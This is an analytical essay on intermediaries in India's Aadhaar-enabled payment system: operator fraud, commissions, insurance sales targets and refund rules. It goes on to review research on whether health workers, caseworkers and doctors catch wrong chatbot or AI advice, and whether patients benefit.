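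MicroSave attributes about 11 percent of the 1.13 million cyber financial fraud cases registered in India in 2023 to AePS. That is some 124,000 cases, or 37 times the latest official count. Fraud may have fallen since then, but most of the gap is probably due to differences in what was counted. An audit like Annan's in Ghana would give a much better estimate than either figure.

### What an operator earns

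Operators depend on commissions, which are small for withdrawals. The customer's bank pays a fee of 0.5 percent of the amount or Rs 15, whichever is lower. This fee has not changed for nearly a decade, according to Business Standard's *UPI MDR debate sparks fresh calls for revision of AePS interchange fees* (2026). On a withdrawal of Rs 2,000 the fee is Rs 10, and by one industry estimate from 2024 the operator keeps Rs 5 to 7 after tax and the shares of the bank and NPCI. An operator who sold Rs 2,000 of groceries would keep about Rs 160.

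An operator who earns Rs 6 per withdrawal needs about 1,700 honest withdrawals to match the Rs 10,000 from selling a login, and more than 80 to match keeping an extra Rs 500 from one customer. Because the fee is capped at Rs 15 per withdrawal, operators also earn more by splitting large ones. Withdrawing Rs 6,000 earns the operator Rs 15 if done all at once and Rs 30 if done in two halves. Splitting is not theft, but customers who are used to pressing a finger twice may be less suspicious when a dishonest operator asks them to.

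RBI's rules forbid operators to charge customers, but some do. In one industrial area, Singh and Gupta found that some migrant labourers knowingly paid their operator an unauthorised charge because they preferred paying to going to a bank. Other customers were unsure whether he was allowed to charge. Many operators were unsure how their commission worked, and the busiest ones resented the corporate business correspondent's share.

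Low pay does not make everyone dishonest. Singh and Gupta also met an operator who, when a technical fault had blocked a customer's account, lent the customer his own money in an emergency. In another village, a customer whose deposit kept failing left the cash with the operator and asked him to pay it in later. This trust helps people who live a taxi ride from the nearest branch, but it also means money changes hands without any record.

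A higher commission might reduce fraud by giving operators more to lose, but it would also give them a stronger reason to push transactions that customers don't need. The executives who ask for one in Business Standard run or represent operator networks, so they would benefit whether or not fraud fell. Policy Circle instead proposes fixed retainers, bonuses for serving small accounts and penalties for refusing service.

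### Targets for selling insurance

Operators also have sales targets for products including the insurance policies that the labourer's family had refused. Article 14 obtained letters in which companies disabled operators' monetary transactions as punishment for missing enrolment targets. The punishment is severe because operators have no salary and, according to Business Standard, earn more than 60 percent of their income from deposits and withdrawals. In October 2022 Aryavart Bank, a regional rural bank, indefinitely suspended the monetary transactions of all its operators so that they would concentrate on clearing a backlog of enrolments.

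An operator in Bihar gave Article 14 more than 100 screenshots from a WhatsApp group run by Save Solutions, a corporate BC that worked for SBI. They showed senior company officials threatening at least 44 times in August and September 2022 to suspend or terminate operators who missed their targets. In one message, a district coordinator told operators who had no customers to approach people, open accounts for them and pay the Rs 20 accident insurance premium themselves. The coordinator denied sending the message or making threats. In separate recordings, coordinators complained of pressure from the company, company officials complained of pressure from the bank, and bank officials said the pressure came from the government.

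Five operators told Article 14 that they had enrolled people without consent, using fingerprints taken through AePS. They said that 80 to 90 percent of enrolments were made this way, and that they enrolled 100 to 250 people every couple of months.

SBI replied that fraudulent use of fingerprints was a remote possibility because kiosks announce each transaction aloud. One SBI operator said that kiosks did not do this in practice. The bank also said that it had added a delay between transactions, and that whether companies could suspend operators over targets was a matter between the companies and the operators. Save Solutions did not answer Article 14's questions.

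The figure of 80 to 90 percent may be unreliable. It comes from five operators, who can't represent a national network of hundreds of thousands and were unhappy enough to speak to a reporter. They estimated the share from memory and had an obvious interest in blaming their employers. All but one insisted on anonymity, so their accounts are hard for others to check. On the other hand, they were confessing to fraud, which people seldom do to make themselves look better. In an earlier investigation by the same reporter, operators of nine kiosks in three states also confirmed the practice.

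The evidence of pressure includes letters, a bank's written order and dated messages, so it is stronger than the evidence of how many enrolments lacked consent, but it is nearly four years old. The government told banks in November 2022 to curb unethical insurance sales, and operators said early in 2023 that the practice was continuing. A bank could check whether it is still happening by calling a random sample of newly insured customers and asking whether they knew about the policy.

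Operators who objected told Article 14 that branch and regional managers routinely ignored their complaints. When one wrote to the chairperson of SBI, his company demanded to know why it should not terminate him.

### Who pays when a customer reports fraud

NPCI's 2022 guidelines set out how two banks decide which of them bears a loss. The customer's bank has five working days to report the fraud to NPCI, which has two days to inform the operator's bank. That bank has ten days to investigate. If it accepts responsibility, it must send the money within three days, and the customer's bank must pass it on within two more. A customer whose claim succeeds should therefore get her money back within 22 working days.

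The operator's bank bears the loss if the operator colluded with fraudsters, was already on NPCI's blacklist, or can't be reached. It also bears the loss if its investigation is late or inconclusive. The customer's bank bears the loss if it linked the wrong Aadhaar number to the account, if the customer was involved in the fraud, or if more than 90 days passed before the fraud was reported.

When an investigation is inconclusive, the operator's bank pays. This rule is sensible because the customer has almost no evidence of what happened at the counter, while the bank chose the operator and can require him to keep records.

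But the guidelines apply only when the customer and the operator use different banks. They cover withdrawals, deposits, transfers and payments to merchants, and don't mention insurance enrolments. Both limits would have excluded the labourer's relatives, who opened SBI accounts at an SBI kiosk and then lost money to insurance premiums.

The bank that is liable under NPCI's rules may not end up paying. MicroSave reports that banks deduct disputed sums from what they owe the corporate business correspondent (BC) each month, before anyone has agreed who is responsible. It estimates the corporate BC's usual liability at Rs 2,500 to 50,000 per customer. The operator can lose his login and his income until he proves his innocence.

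Some customers exploit rules that give them the benefit of the doubt. MicroSave describes people who make a genuine withdrawal, notice that the operator kept no record and had no camera, and claim one to three months later that it was fraudulent. In other cases the operator colludes with the customer. These accounts come from banks and corporate BCs, which have to pay such claims and so have an interest in casting doubt on them, but under such rules some false claims will be paid.

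RBI told the finance ministry that it keeps no record of refunds, so it is hard to say how many victims recover their money. Business Today's *Digital payment frauds* (2026) puts recoveries at 6.66 percent of the money involved in all reported digital payment frauds between 2021–22 and September 2025. Kashmir Life reports a much higher rate for Aadhaar-linked fraud, with Rs 7.6 million of Rs 10.6 million, or 72 percent, recovered in 1,346 cases. Banks may have been more successful with small sums, but the rate also covers only cases that they had already accepted as fraud. MicroSave's research suggests that only 17 percent of people who complained got all their money back, though that figure may include other kinds of digital fraud.

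In June, RBI (2026) issued new rules for commercial banks, regional rural banks and several other types of bank, which take effect on 1 January 2027. According to a law firm's summary, Economic Laws Practice's *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026), a bank that wants to refuse a refund must prove that the customer was negligent. A customer who loses up to Rs 50,000 can also claim 85 percent of the loss, up to Rs 25,000, once in her lifetime, but only for fraud in the first year of the new rules. For an average AePS fraud of Rs 6,600, she could claim about Rs 5,600.

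The protection AePS customers get under the rules may depend on how banks classify a dishonest operator. If his theft counts as internal bank fraud, the customer owes nothing. If it counts as a third-party breach, she is fully protected only if she reports it within five days. The compensation scheme has the same deadline and requires her to complain to both her bank and the national cybercrime service. Five days is very little time for someone who learns of a theft on her next visit to the kiosk. The rules also treat failure to update a registered phone number as negligence, which could easily count against people who change numbers often or share a phone.

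### Kiran and the moral crumple zone

MicroSave tells a story, based on real incidents but with the names changed, about Kiran, a 28-year-old operator near Varanasi in Uttar Pradesh. A customer called Radha asked about a farm subsidy and checked her balance, which was Rs 6,300 (about $75). A month later she returned with her grandson and accused Kiran of withdrawing all of it. Kiran advised her to complain to her bank and the police. The police registered a case against Kiran with three charges, and she faced arrest and the loss of her operator's ID.

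An operator called Gautam had withdrawn the money in Hardoi, about 400 km away, while Radha was at Kiran's kiosk. A few days before that visit, someone had asked Radha to verify her Aadhaar number and fingerprint again for a subsidy programme, and could have copied the fingerprint then. MicroSave thinks malicious software on Kiran's phone probably played a part too. Gautam's bank accepted liability and Radha got her money back. The police arrested Gautam, and his bank had him added to the blacklist.

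Radha reasonably suspected Kiran, because she had given Kiran her fingerprint on the day the money disappeared and had never heard of Gautam. MicroSave recommends that passbooks and bank statements identify the operator and location of each transaction. An entry showing that the transaction took place in Hardoi would have cleared Kiran before anyone went to the police.

Kiran was in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the people who operate complex automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. These operators protect the technological system instead, because the blame for its failure falls on them even though they had only limited control over what it did. Elish's examples include the crew of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

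Kiran was the first person to face charges, although she had no control over the network that accepted a copied fingerprint in another district. Her case differs from Elish's examples because another person had committed a crime and the banks' records eventually cleared her. According to MicroSave, customers often continue to distrust operators who have been found innocent, so being cleared may not have fully restored her customers' trust.

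It is reasonable to hold operators who enrolled customers without consent partly responsible, because they knew what they were doing and could have refused, although they risked losing their income. But punishing them is not enough. If a bank keeps sales targets that make honest operators lose their jobs, another operator will soon do the same thing.

### Could the same happen with AI?

An organisation that gives health workers a chatbot will want them to use it, and can easily count the questions they send. If their pay or jobs depended on that count, the workers could send questions they didn't need answered. The service would then appear popular in the log, much as thousands of customers appeared willing in the insurance records.

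A target for following the AI's advice would be more dangerous than a target for using it. A caseworker who has to agree with a system 95 percent of the time can't reject more than one recommendation in 20, even if she believes three of them are wrong. She would still officially be the human who checks the system, and she might still take the blame when a wrong decision harmed someone.

There seems to be no direct evidence that adoption targets have had these effects on community health workers who use chatbots. In Salumbar, supervisors could not see the ASHAs' chats, so they could not easily enforce a quota.

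The closest evidence comes from American health insurance. In 2023 the news outlet STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews, that a UnitedHealth subsidiary told case managers to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 percent of the length an algorithm had predicted. Employees who departed from the predictions risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth said the algorithm was only a guide and did not determine coverage. Insurers save money when patients leave early, a motive for such targets that a public health programme may lack. Still, the case shows that an employer can take away an intermediary's power to reject an AI system's output without changing the software or removing the human.

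Liability for AI advice would also be harder to settle than liability for a withdrawal. Radha had lost a definite sum, and the network's records could trace it to one terminal. A patient may never know that bad advice harmed her, and the chatbot's log doesn't include what the health worker told her, so investigations would often be inconclusive. A deployer could adopt NPCI's rule for such cases and bear the loss unless it can show what went wrong. Neither the patient nor the health worker would then have to pay for gaps in the deployer's records.

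## Whether intermediaries catch wrong AI answers

Penalties for cheating don't stop a health worker from passing on a wrong answer in good faith. She can protect the patient from wrong answers only if she can tell them from right ones.

An intermediary can over-rely on AI by following wrong advice, or under-rely on it by rejecting right advice. Researchers measure both by deliberately mixing wrong advice with right advice and counting how much of each people follow. They need both counts because a worker who rejects everything never over-relies, but also does nothing to separate right advice from wrong.

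Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, traces the idea to aviation research. Most experiments since then have tested doctors, but one tested ASHAs.

### The same advice in four styles

For *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) worked with Khushi Baby, the organisation that introduced ASHABot, to test 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan in August 2024. The ASHAs had 15 years of experience on average, and none had used a language-model chatbot.

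The researchers wrote each piece of advice in four styles. In the neutral style, the advice on the BCG vaccine was to give it to a baby at birth, or within the first year if that was missed. The second style added that 84 percent of ASHAs in the block did this. The third attributed the advice to Radhika, an ASHA in the area, and the fourth to health department guidelines. Each style had its own name and picture, such as the department's emblem.

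Each ASHA compared the styles in pairs and chose the one she preferred. She then read four mocked-up exchanges with a chatbot and said whether she would follow the advice in each. About half of the advice was wrong. Two of the questions were clear-cut, with a definite answer in the official ASHA training. The other two were ambiguous because local circumstances made the training's answer hard to act on. In one of these, a woman wants to give birth in a health facility but her family objects. The right advice was to keep counselling the family, and the wrong advice was to stop.

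In clear-cut cases the ASHAs followed 84.7 percent of the right answers and 58.7 percent of the wrong ones. Wadhwa and colleagues call the difference, 26 percentage points, calibrated trust. It would be 100 points for someone who followed every right answer and no wrong ones, and zero for someone who couldn't tell them apart. In ambiguous cases it was 24 points. These figures are averages, and the results differed greatly between the styles.

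| Style | Clear-cut: right answers followed | Clear-cut: wrong answers followed | Ambiguous: right answers followed | Ambiguous: wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.8% | 55.6% | 85.7% | 53.3% |
| What most ASHAs do | 86.7% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| A fellow ASHA's story | 75.0% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 100.0% |
| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 7.1% |

The ASHAs followed wrong advice more often than right advice when it was presented as a fellow ASHA's story. When it was presented in the health department's voice, they rejected nearly all the wrong advice and still accepted about nine-tenths of the right advice. Yet the story was the most popular style, winning 53 of its 61 comparisons, while the department's voice won 11.

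ASHAs' reasons for liking the story had little to do with accuracy. One recalled entering 1,000 vaccine vials in a record instead of 100. When she asked her supervisor how to correct it, he scolded her in front of 15 other ASHAs, and she stopped asking about her mistakes. A chatbot that felt like a colleague seemed safer to ask. This is a problem for deployers because the style that best exposed errors might also discourage workers from asking questions.

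### Why the official voice exposed errors

Wadhwa and colleagues think that the official style made ASHAs pause. One said she already knew the right answer, but the formal wording made her slow down and compare, so she noticed the mistake. The story had the opposite effect. One wrong answer stated that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not have it later. This confused one ASHA, who had never heard of such a rule. But the answer added that another ASHA at her health centre had given the same advice, so she accepted it and supposed the rule was new.

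Another possible explanation is that the styles changed what the ASHAs had to judge. In the childbirth example, the official version of the wrong answer stated that, under health department guidelines, ASHAs should not insist if the family refuses. An ASHA who had learned the guidelines could recognise this as false. The story version reported only that a local ASHA had stopped counselling when a family resisted, which could easily be true. An ASHA who said yes to that may have been making a reasonable judgement about what is feasible in a village, and the researchers accept that trusting a peer usually serves ASHAs well.

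If this is right, the official voice will help much less with questions that the training didn't cover. All the test questions came from the ASHA curriculum or closely related material, so most participants could compare the advice with what they had learned. In practice, workers often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer. A wrong answer in the government's name might then be more persuasive than one in a neutral style.

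The numbers behind the table are also small. The percentages correspond to between 11 and 21 answers each. The 9.1 percent is one wrong answer followed out of 11, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0 to 41 percent, and the 90 percent is 18 out of 20, with an interval from 68 to 99 percent. The difference between those two styles is therefore too large to put down to chance, but most of the smaller differences in the table are not. (The paper prints identical regression coefficients for clear-cut and ambiguous cases, probably by mistake, so the percentages are the safer guide.)

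The study also recorded only what the ASHAs said they would do. Some who said yes might have checked with a nurse-midwife before acting, and some who said no might have changed their minds with a patient waiting. Half of the advice was deliberately wrong, whereas field workers in ASHABot's pilot had marked 3 percent of answers as inaccurate.

### When rejecting answers reduces errors

The AI's error rate matters because a worker can only remove errors the AI has made, and she can add one whenever the AI is right. Simple algebra shows when she removes more errors than she adds.

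Let p be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong. Let a be the share of right answers the worker follows, o the share of wrong answers she follows, and h the chance that she gets the question right after rejecting the AI's answer. She removes an error when the AI is wrong, she rejects its answer and her own is right. She adds an error when the AI is right, she rejects its answer and her own is wrong. Compared with a worker who passes on every answer unchanged, she therefore lowers the error rate only if

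p × (1 − o) × h > (1 − p) × (1 − a) × (1 − h)

The experiment gives values for a and o but not for h, because the ASHAs did not have to supply a better answer. If we assume h is 0.7, the two sides are equal when p is about 14 percent, based on the pooled figures for clear-cut cases. The worker's rejections then do more good than harm only if the AI is wrong more often than that.

If a chatbot is wrong 30 percent of the time, it gives 300 wrong answers out of 1,000. The worker rejects 124 of these and corrects 87 of the ones she rejects. She also rejects 107 of the 700 right answers and replaces 32 of those with mistakes of her own. Patients end up with about 245 wrong answers instead of 300.

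If the chatbot is instead wrong 3 percent of the time and the worker behaves exactly as before, she corrects about 9 of the 30 wrong answers. She also rejects 148 right answers and gets 44 of those questions wrong, so her patients receive about 66 wrong answers. They are much better off than with the worse chatbot, but they would have received only 30 wrong answers if she had passed on everything.

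She can still do better with the chatbot than without it. If she is also right 70 percent of the time alone, she makes 300 errors per 1,000 questions, and using a good chatbot, even poorly, removes most of them. With the pooled figures, the chatbot reduces her errors as long as it is wrong less than about 38 percent of the time.

The break-even rate depends heavily on the style of the advice and on the assumed value of h:

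| Figures used (clear-cut cases) | h = 0.5 | h = 0.7 | h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All styles pooled | 27% | 14% | 4% |
| Health department | 9% | 4% | 1% |
| A fellow ASHA's story | 71% | 52% | 22% |

Workers can improve on a fairly good AI when its advice is written in the department's voice, but when the advice is told as a colleague's story, they would improve only on an AI that is wrong more than half the time. This second figure is fragile because it is based partly on 12 right answers, of which the ASHAs followed nine. If they had followed 11, the break-even error rate at h = 0.7 would have been 26 percent. In ambiguous cases, the story has no break-even rate because the ASHAs rejected none of its wrong answers and so corrected no errors.

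The formula makes several assumptions that may not hold:

- The worker is equally likely to be right after rejecting a right answer and after rejecting a wrong one. On a question with only two possible answers, this is impossible. Rejecting the right answer makes her wrong, and rejecting the wrong one makes her right, and the pooled break-even rate rises to 27 percent.
- All errors do the same amount of harm. If a wrong AI answer did five times as much harm as a mistake of the worker's own, the pooled break-even rate would fall to about 2 percent at h = 0.7.
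- Her behaviour doesn't change with the quality of the AI. ASHABot's users double-checked less and less over time, so workers with a reliable chatbot may reject fewer right answers than the ASHAs in the experiment did, and fewer wrong ones.
- She passes on whatever she accepts without distorting it, and the patient acts on it.

Wadhwa and colleagues worry more about over-reliance than under-reliance, mainly because they expect it to do more harm. They argue that an ASHA who rejects right advice falls back on her training, her supervisor and her peers, so at worst the chatbot hasn't helped, whereas one who accepts wrong advice may give the wrong dose. This is a good argument for caution about doses and referrals. It is weaker where the usual standard of care is poor, since a patient who misses out on right advice can be seriously harmed too.

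### Benefits caseworkers with good and bad chatbots

An experiment with caseworkers in Los Angeles comes close to testing the prediction that an intermediary who helps when the AI is weak can get in the way when the AI is better. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 non-profit caseworkers who help clients apply for public benefits. The caseworkers answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food assistance in California. Thirty-one had no help. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53 percent for some caseworkers to 100 percent for others.

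Caseworkers without help got 49 percent right, so an h of 0.7 would be too high for questions this difficult. Caseworkers scored 57 percent with the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 percent of the time. They scored 73 percent with chatbots that were right 80 to 93 percent of the time, and 76 percent with the most accurate ones, which were right 96 to 100 percent of the time.

A caseworker who copied every answer from the best chatbots would have scored at least 96 percent. Caseworkers who used these chatbots scored at least 20 points lower because they rejected some of the suggestions. On hard questions, even those whose chatbot was always right scored 65 percent. Gosciak and colleagues call this shortfall an "AI underreliance plateau" and found that it began when the chatbot was about 80 percent accurate. That roughly matches the formula, though the exact point is uncertain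 because there were so few caseworkers at each accuracy level.

The caseworkers did not adjust to their chatbot's accuracy. They reported following about 70 percent of suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots. The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (correlation 0.04). Some caseworkers were simply more inclined to agree than others. This supports the assumption that behaviour stays the same as the AI improves, at least over 45 questions without feedback on their answers.

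Caseworkers also followed wrong suggestions on questions they could have answered alone. In the study, 35 questions appeared with a wrong suggestion for at least some caseworkers. On the easy ones, caseworkers without help got 75 percent right, but those who saw a wrong suggestion got 30 percent right. Across all 35, caseworkers got 38 percent right without help, 18.5 percent with a wrong suggestion and 73 percent with a right one.

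Gosciak and colleagues conclude that, as chatbots improve, people ignoring right suggestions will be a much larger problem than people following wrong ones. Wadhwa and colleagues designed their study around the opposite concern. Much of this disagreement comes from the different error rates the two teams had in mind. When half the answers are wrong, following wrong answers is the larger problem. At an error rate of 3 percent, there are about 32 right answers that people could reject for every wrong one they could follow.

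Real chatbots for benefits work may not be that accurate yet. The chatbot that inspired the study, made by the company Nava, answered 85 percent of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly. On a set of 89 questions, it scored 85 percent in multiple-choice form but 76 percent when it had to answer in its own words, as it would for a caseworker. An error rate of 15 to 24 percent is close to break-even for a range of plausible values of h, so it is hard to say whether caseworkers' rejections would help or harm their clients.

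The test was in some ways easier than real work, because the caseworkers didn't have to write their own questions to the chatbot and the researchers had chosen the most helpful correct suggestions available. It was harder in other ways, because the researchers had also chosen the most plausible wrong suggestions and asked the caseworkers not to look anything up. About 37 percent of participants failed an attention check, a rate the researchers think may be fairly representative of busy caseworkers.

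### Does expertise protect against wrong advice?

Experiments with doctors suggest that having more training than an ASHA helps an intermediary catch errors, but not reliably.

The best-known study is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 45.5 percent.

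These falls overstate the harm done by the wrong suggestions, because nobody read the mammograms without AI suggestions. The researchers listed this as a limitation, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Part of the fall comes from losing the help of a right suggestion, and the cases with wrong suggestions may have been harder to begin with. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and Sánchez points out that this is far more than for systems in clinical use.

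In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, which makes the AI's effect easier to isolate. On some scans with no aneurysm, the AI falsely marked one. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the mark, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both times. Community health workers have much less clinical training than even the inexperienced readers, so they would probably be at least as easy to mislead on a question they hadn't studied.

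An AI system can also mislead people by leaving something out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten readers in Britain's breast-screening programme. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI had failed to mark was 71 percent when they worked alone and 39 percent with the AI's help. A chatbot could similarly mislead someone by giving sensible advice about a headache in pregnancy without mentioning that the headache can be a danger sign. Omissions may be harder to notice than a wrong dose, because nothing in the answer is false. None of the experiments with ASHAs or caseworkers seems to have tested omissions separately.

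Some people who appear to follow wrong advice would have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026). Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients, and an AI assistant produced suggestions in all of them but displayed them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for doctors who couldn't.

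The difference of 17 points could be due to chance, but the 39 percent is a reason for caution about the other studies. Wadhwa and colleagues didn't test ASHAs without a chatbot, so some of the 58.7 percent who followed wrong advice may have believed it already. An intermediary who shares the AI's mistakes won't catch them, whether or not she trusts machines. The same doctors did better overall with the assistant, including the right diagnosis among their three guesses 75 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent without it.

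People defer to human experts too. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, doctors received the same wrong advice, which they believed came from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. An ASHA might therefore be just as likely to miss a wrong answer from her supervisor as one from an AI system.

### Training people to be sceptical

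There is little evidence that teaching people about AI's weaknesses helps them catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

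Doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for those with the original ones, an adjusted difference of 14 points. That difference is an average over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the drop on those was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of doctors in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, which means many of the misled doctors had asked for the advice.

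The course didn't fully protect these doctors from wrong AI answers. Because they had all taken it, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. Still, the course took 20 hours, while the sessions on ASHABot took 15 minutes, so a short warning in one of those sessions would probably have little effect.

Knowledge of the subject may be more useful than knowledge of AI. The experienced readers in the mammogram and aneurysm studies coped better with wrong suggestions, without special training in how the systems worked. Experienced ASHAs in Rajasthan also seemed somewhat more sceptical, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

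### Explanations and warnings

Giving workers the AI's reasons might help them spot bad ones, but research with ASHAs has been discouraging. In *It Cannot Do All of My Work* (2021), Okolo, Kamath and colleagues found that ASHAs knew little about AI but were open to it, and often thought it could not make mistakes. In a later study, *If It Is Easy to Understand, Then It Will Have Value* (2024), they showed ASHAs simple visual explanations of an AI system's diagnostic predictions. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), who summarise both studies, report that ASHAs widely misinterpreted even these.

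According to Wadhwa and colleagues, ASHAs also liked AI outputs because the outputs lent authority to their advice, even when the explanations meant little to them. An ASHA can show a patient an explanation without understanding it. When Sehgal and colleagues tested a chatbot designed only for practising conversations, several ASHAs suggested playing its audio to patients' families or asking it medical questions.

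Explanations don't necessarily help doctors catch wrong AI answers. Sánchez argues that the usual kind, which a separate method generates after the AI has made its prediction, can increase trust without helping the doctor tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations are more useful when they point to something the worker can check, such as the exact sentence in a guideline. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify. A health worker who is with a patient and has no phone signal may find it hard to check a citation.

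Warnings pose a different problem because they can reduce trust in right answers as well as wrong ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's answers were right and less accurate when its answers were wrong. Lowering trust in all answers would therefore probably lead people to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones. If a warning made ASHAs follow 10 percentage points fewer of both right and wrong answers, then with a chatbot that is wrong 3 percent of the time and an h of 0.7, the number of wrong answers reaching patients would rise from 66 to 93 per 1,000.

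*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable.

### Pauses, counterarguments and shown uncertainty

A forced pause is meant to make people think before they accept an answer. Wadhwa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which prompts such as "are you sure?" reduced over-reliance, and they interpret the official voice as one such prompt. One of those experiments, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, just as the ASHAs disliked the official voice. A deployer that chooses the design workers say they prefer is therefore likely to choose one that does less to reduce over-reliance.

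Wadhwa and colleagues suggest matching the style to the question, with a friendly voice for general learning and an official voice that cites the guideline for doses and referrals. They also suggest combining the two, so that a colleague's story ends with what the department recommends. They tested neither idea. The experiment used invented stories and statistics, as the researchers told the ASHAs afterwards. A real service would need true ones, and its operators would have to confirm that the department had issued the guidance. The official voice could also lose its effect once workers had read hundreds of such messages.

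Another approach is to show people the case against the AI's answer. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants judged a language model's guess between two answers, and some also saw the model's arguments for each. When the guess was wrong, those who saw the arguments for both answers were more accurate than those who saw none. The result was exploratory but encouraging, because this approach gives people arguments to weigh instead of just telling them to be careful. It would be hard to use on a home visit, since the worker would have to read arguments for both answers, and many health questions have more than two possible answers.

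In an article by the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch recommends showing how probable each output is. In principle, this could help a worker focus her scepticism on the answers most likely to be wrong, but it depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Gosciak and colleagues also note that confidence scores may not improve accuracy when people and AI make similar mistakes.

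Even a good signal helps little if the worker has no better source to consult. Suppose a chatbot that is wrong 3 percent of the time marks 100 of every 1,000 answers as doubtful, including 15 of the 30 wrong ones. The worker passes on the other 900 unchanged and judges the doubtful ones as the ASHAs did, with an h of 0.7. She corrects about four wrong answers but makes about four right ones wrong, so patients still receive about 30 wrong answers. If she instead sent all 100 to a nurse-midwife who got 95 percent of them right, patients would receive 20 wrong answers.

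## Whether patients do better when health workers use AI

Catching a wrong answer does a patient little good if the illness would have cleared up anyway, or if nobody asked about the real problem. Researchers have to follow patients up or examine them again to find out whether they benefit, as teams in Nigeria and Kenya have done. In both countries, the health workers made their own plans and the AI commented on them, so the workers were not just passing on its answers. The workers also had about three years of training, compared with three to four weeks for an ASHA.

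### Two examinations of the same patient

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. Twenty-one health workers took part. Each visit went as follows:

1. The health worker examined the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests, medicines and advice.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it or left it alone.
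3. A physician examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with relevant symptoms, even if nobody had ordered them.
5. The physician read the results and judged both versions of the health worker's plan, without knowing which came after the AI's feedback.

Someone who reads only the notes can judge whether a plan fits what the health worker wrote down, so a bad plan may look sensible if the health worker missed a symptom. The physicians in Kano could notice a missed symptom because they had examined the patient. But the health workers' plans never reached the patients, so the physicians could only estimate the harm the plans would have caused.

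The health workers changed their prescriptions after 54 percent of visits, their diagnoses after 41 percent and their tests after 33 percent. The physicians saw little improvement in the revised plans. They found an error in 64 percent of the original plans, and the rate for revised plans was only 0.9 percentage points lower (95 percent confidence interval from about 4 points lower to 2 points higher). In half the cases, they expected both versions to do equal harm. In the rest, they preferred the revised plan only slightly more often than the original. Their ratings come from 450 visits, because a software error had left the order of the plans unrandomised in the first weeks.

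With the feedback, the share of plans that left out a medicine the patient needed fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38 percent. But the number of tests that physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

Academic physicians who read the notes saw much more improvement in the revised plans than the on-site physicians did. The academics reviewed notes for 59 patients, whom Abaluck and colleagues chose because the on-site physician thought the original plan very harmful or saw a large difference between the original and revised plans. The academics found errors in 63 percent of the original plans and about 48 percent of the revised ones. The on-site physicians' ratings for the same patients showed no significant improvement.

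Much of this disagreement seems to have been about high blood pressure. The AI's feedback changed the plans for patients who had it, even though the researchers had instructed the model to treat it as a low priority and raise it only alongside signs of a severe heart condition. The academics expected these changes to prevent more harm than the on-site physicians expected. The academics may be right, since untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke years later. But the on-site physicians had met the patients and could better judge whether someone who came in about a sore leg would keep taking tablets for years.

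The laboratory results depend less on anyone's opinion. The health workers ordered a blood test for four of the 49 patients with anaemia before the feedback and for five after it. Among the 15 patients with a urinary tract infection, the number tested rose from two to three. The health workers ordered 42 more tests to find those two extra cases. They also ordered 30 fewer malaria tests, which was mostly sensible because the study took place in the dry season and few patients had malaria.

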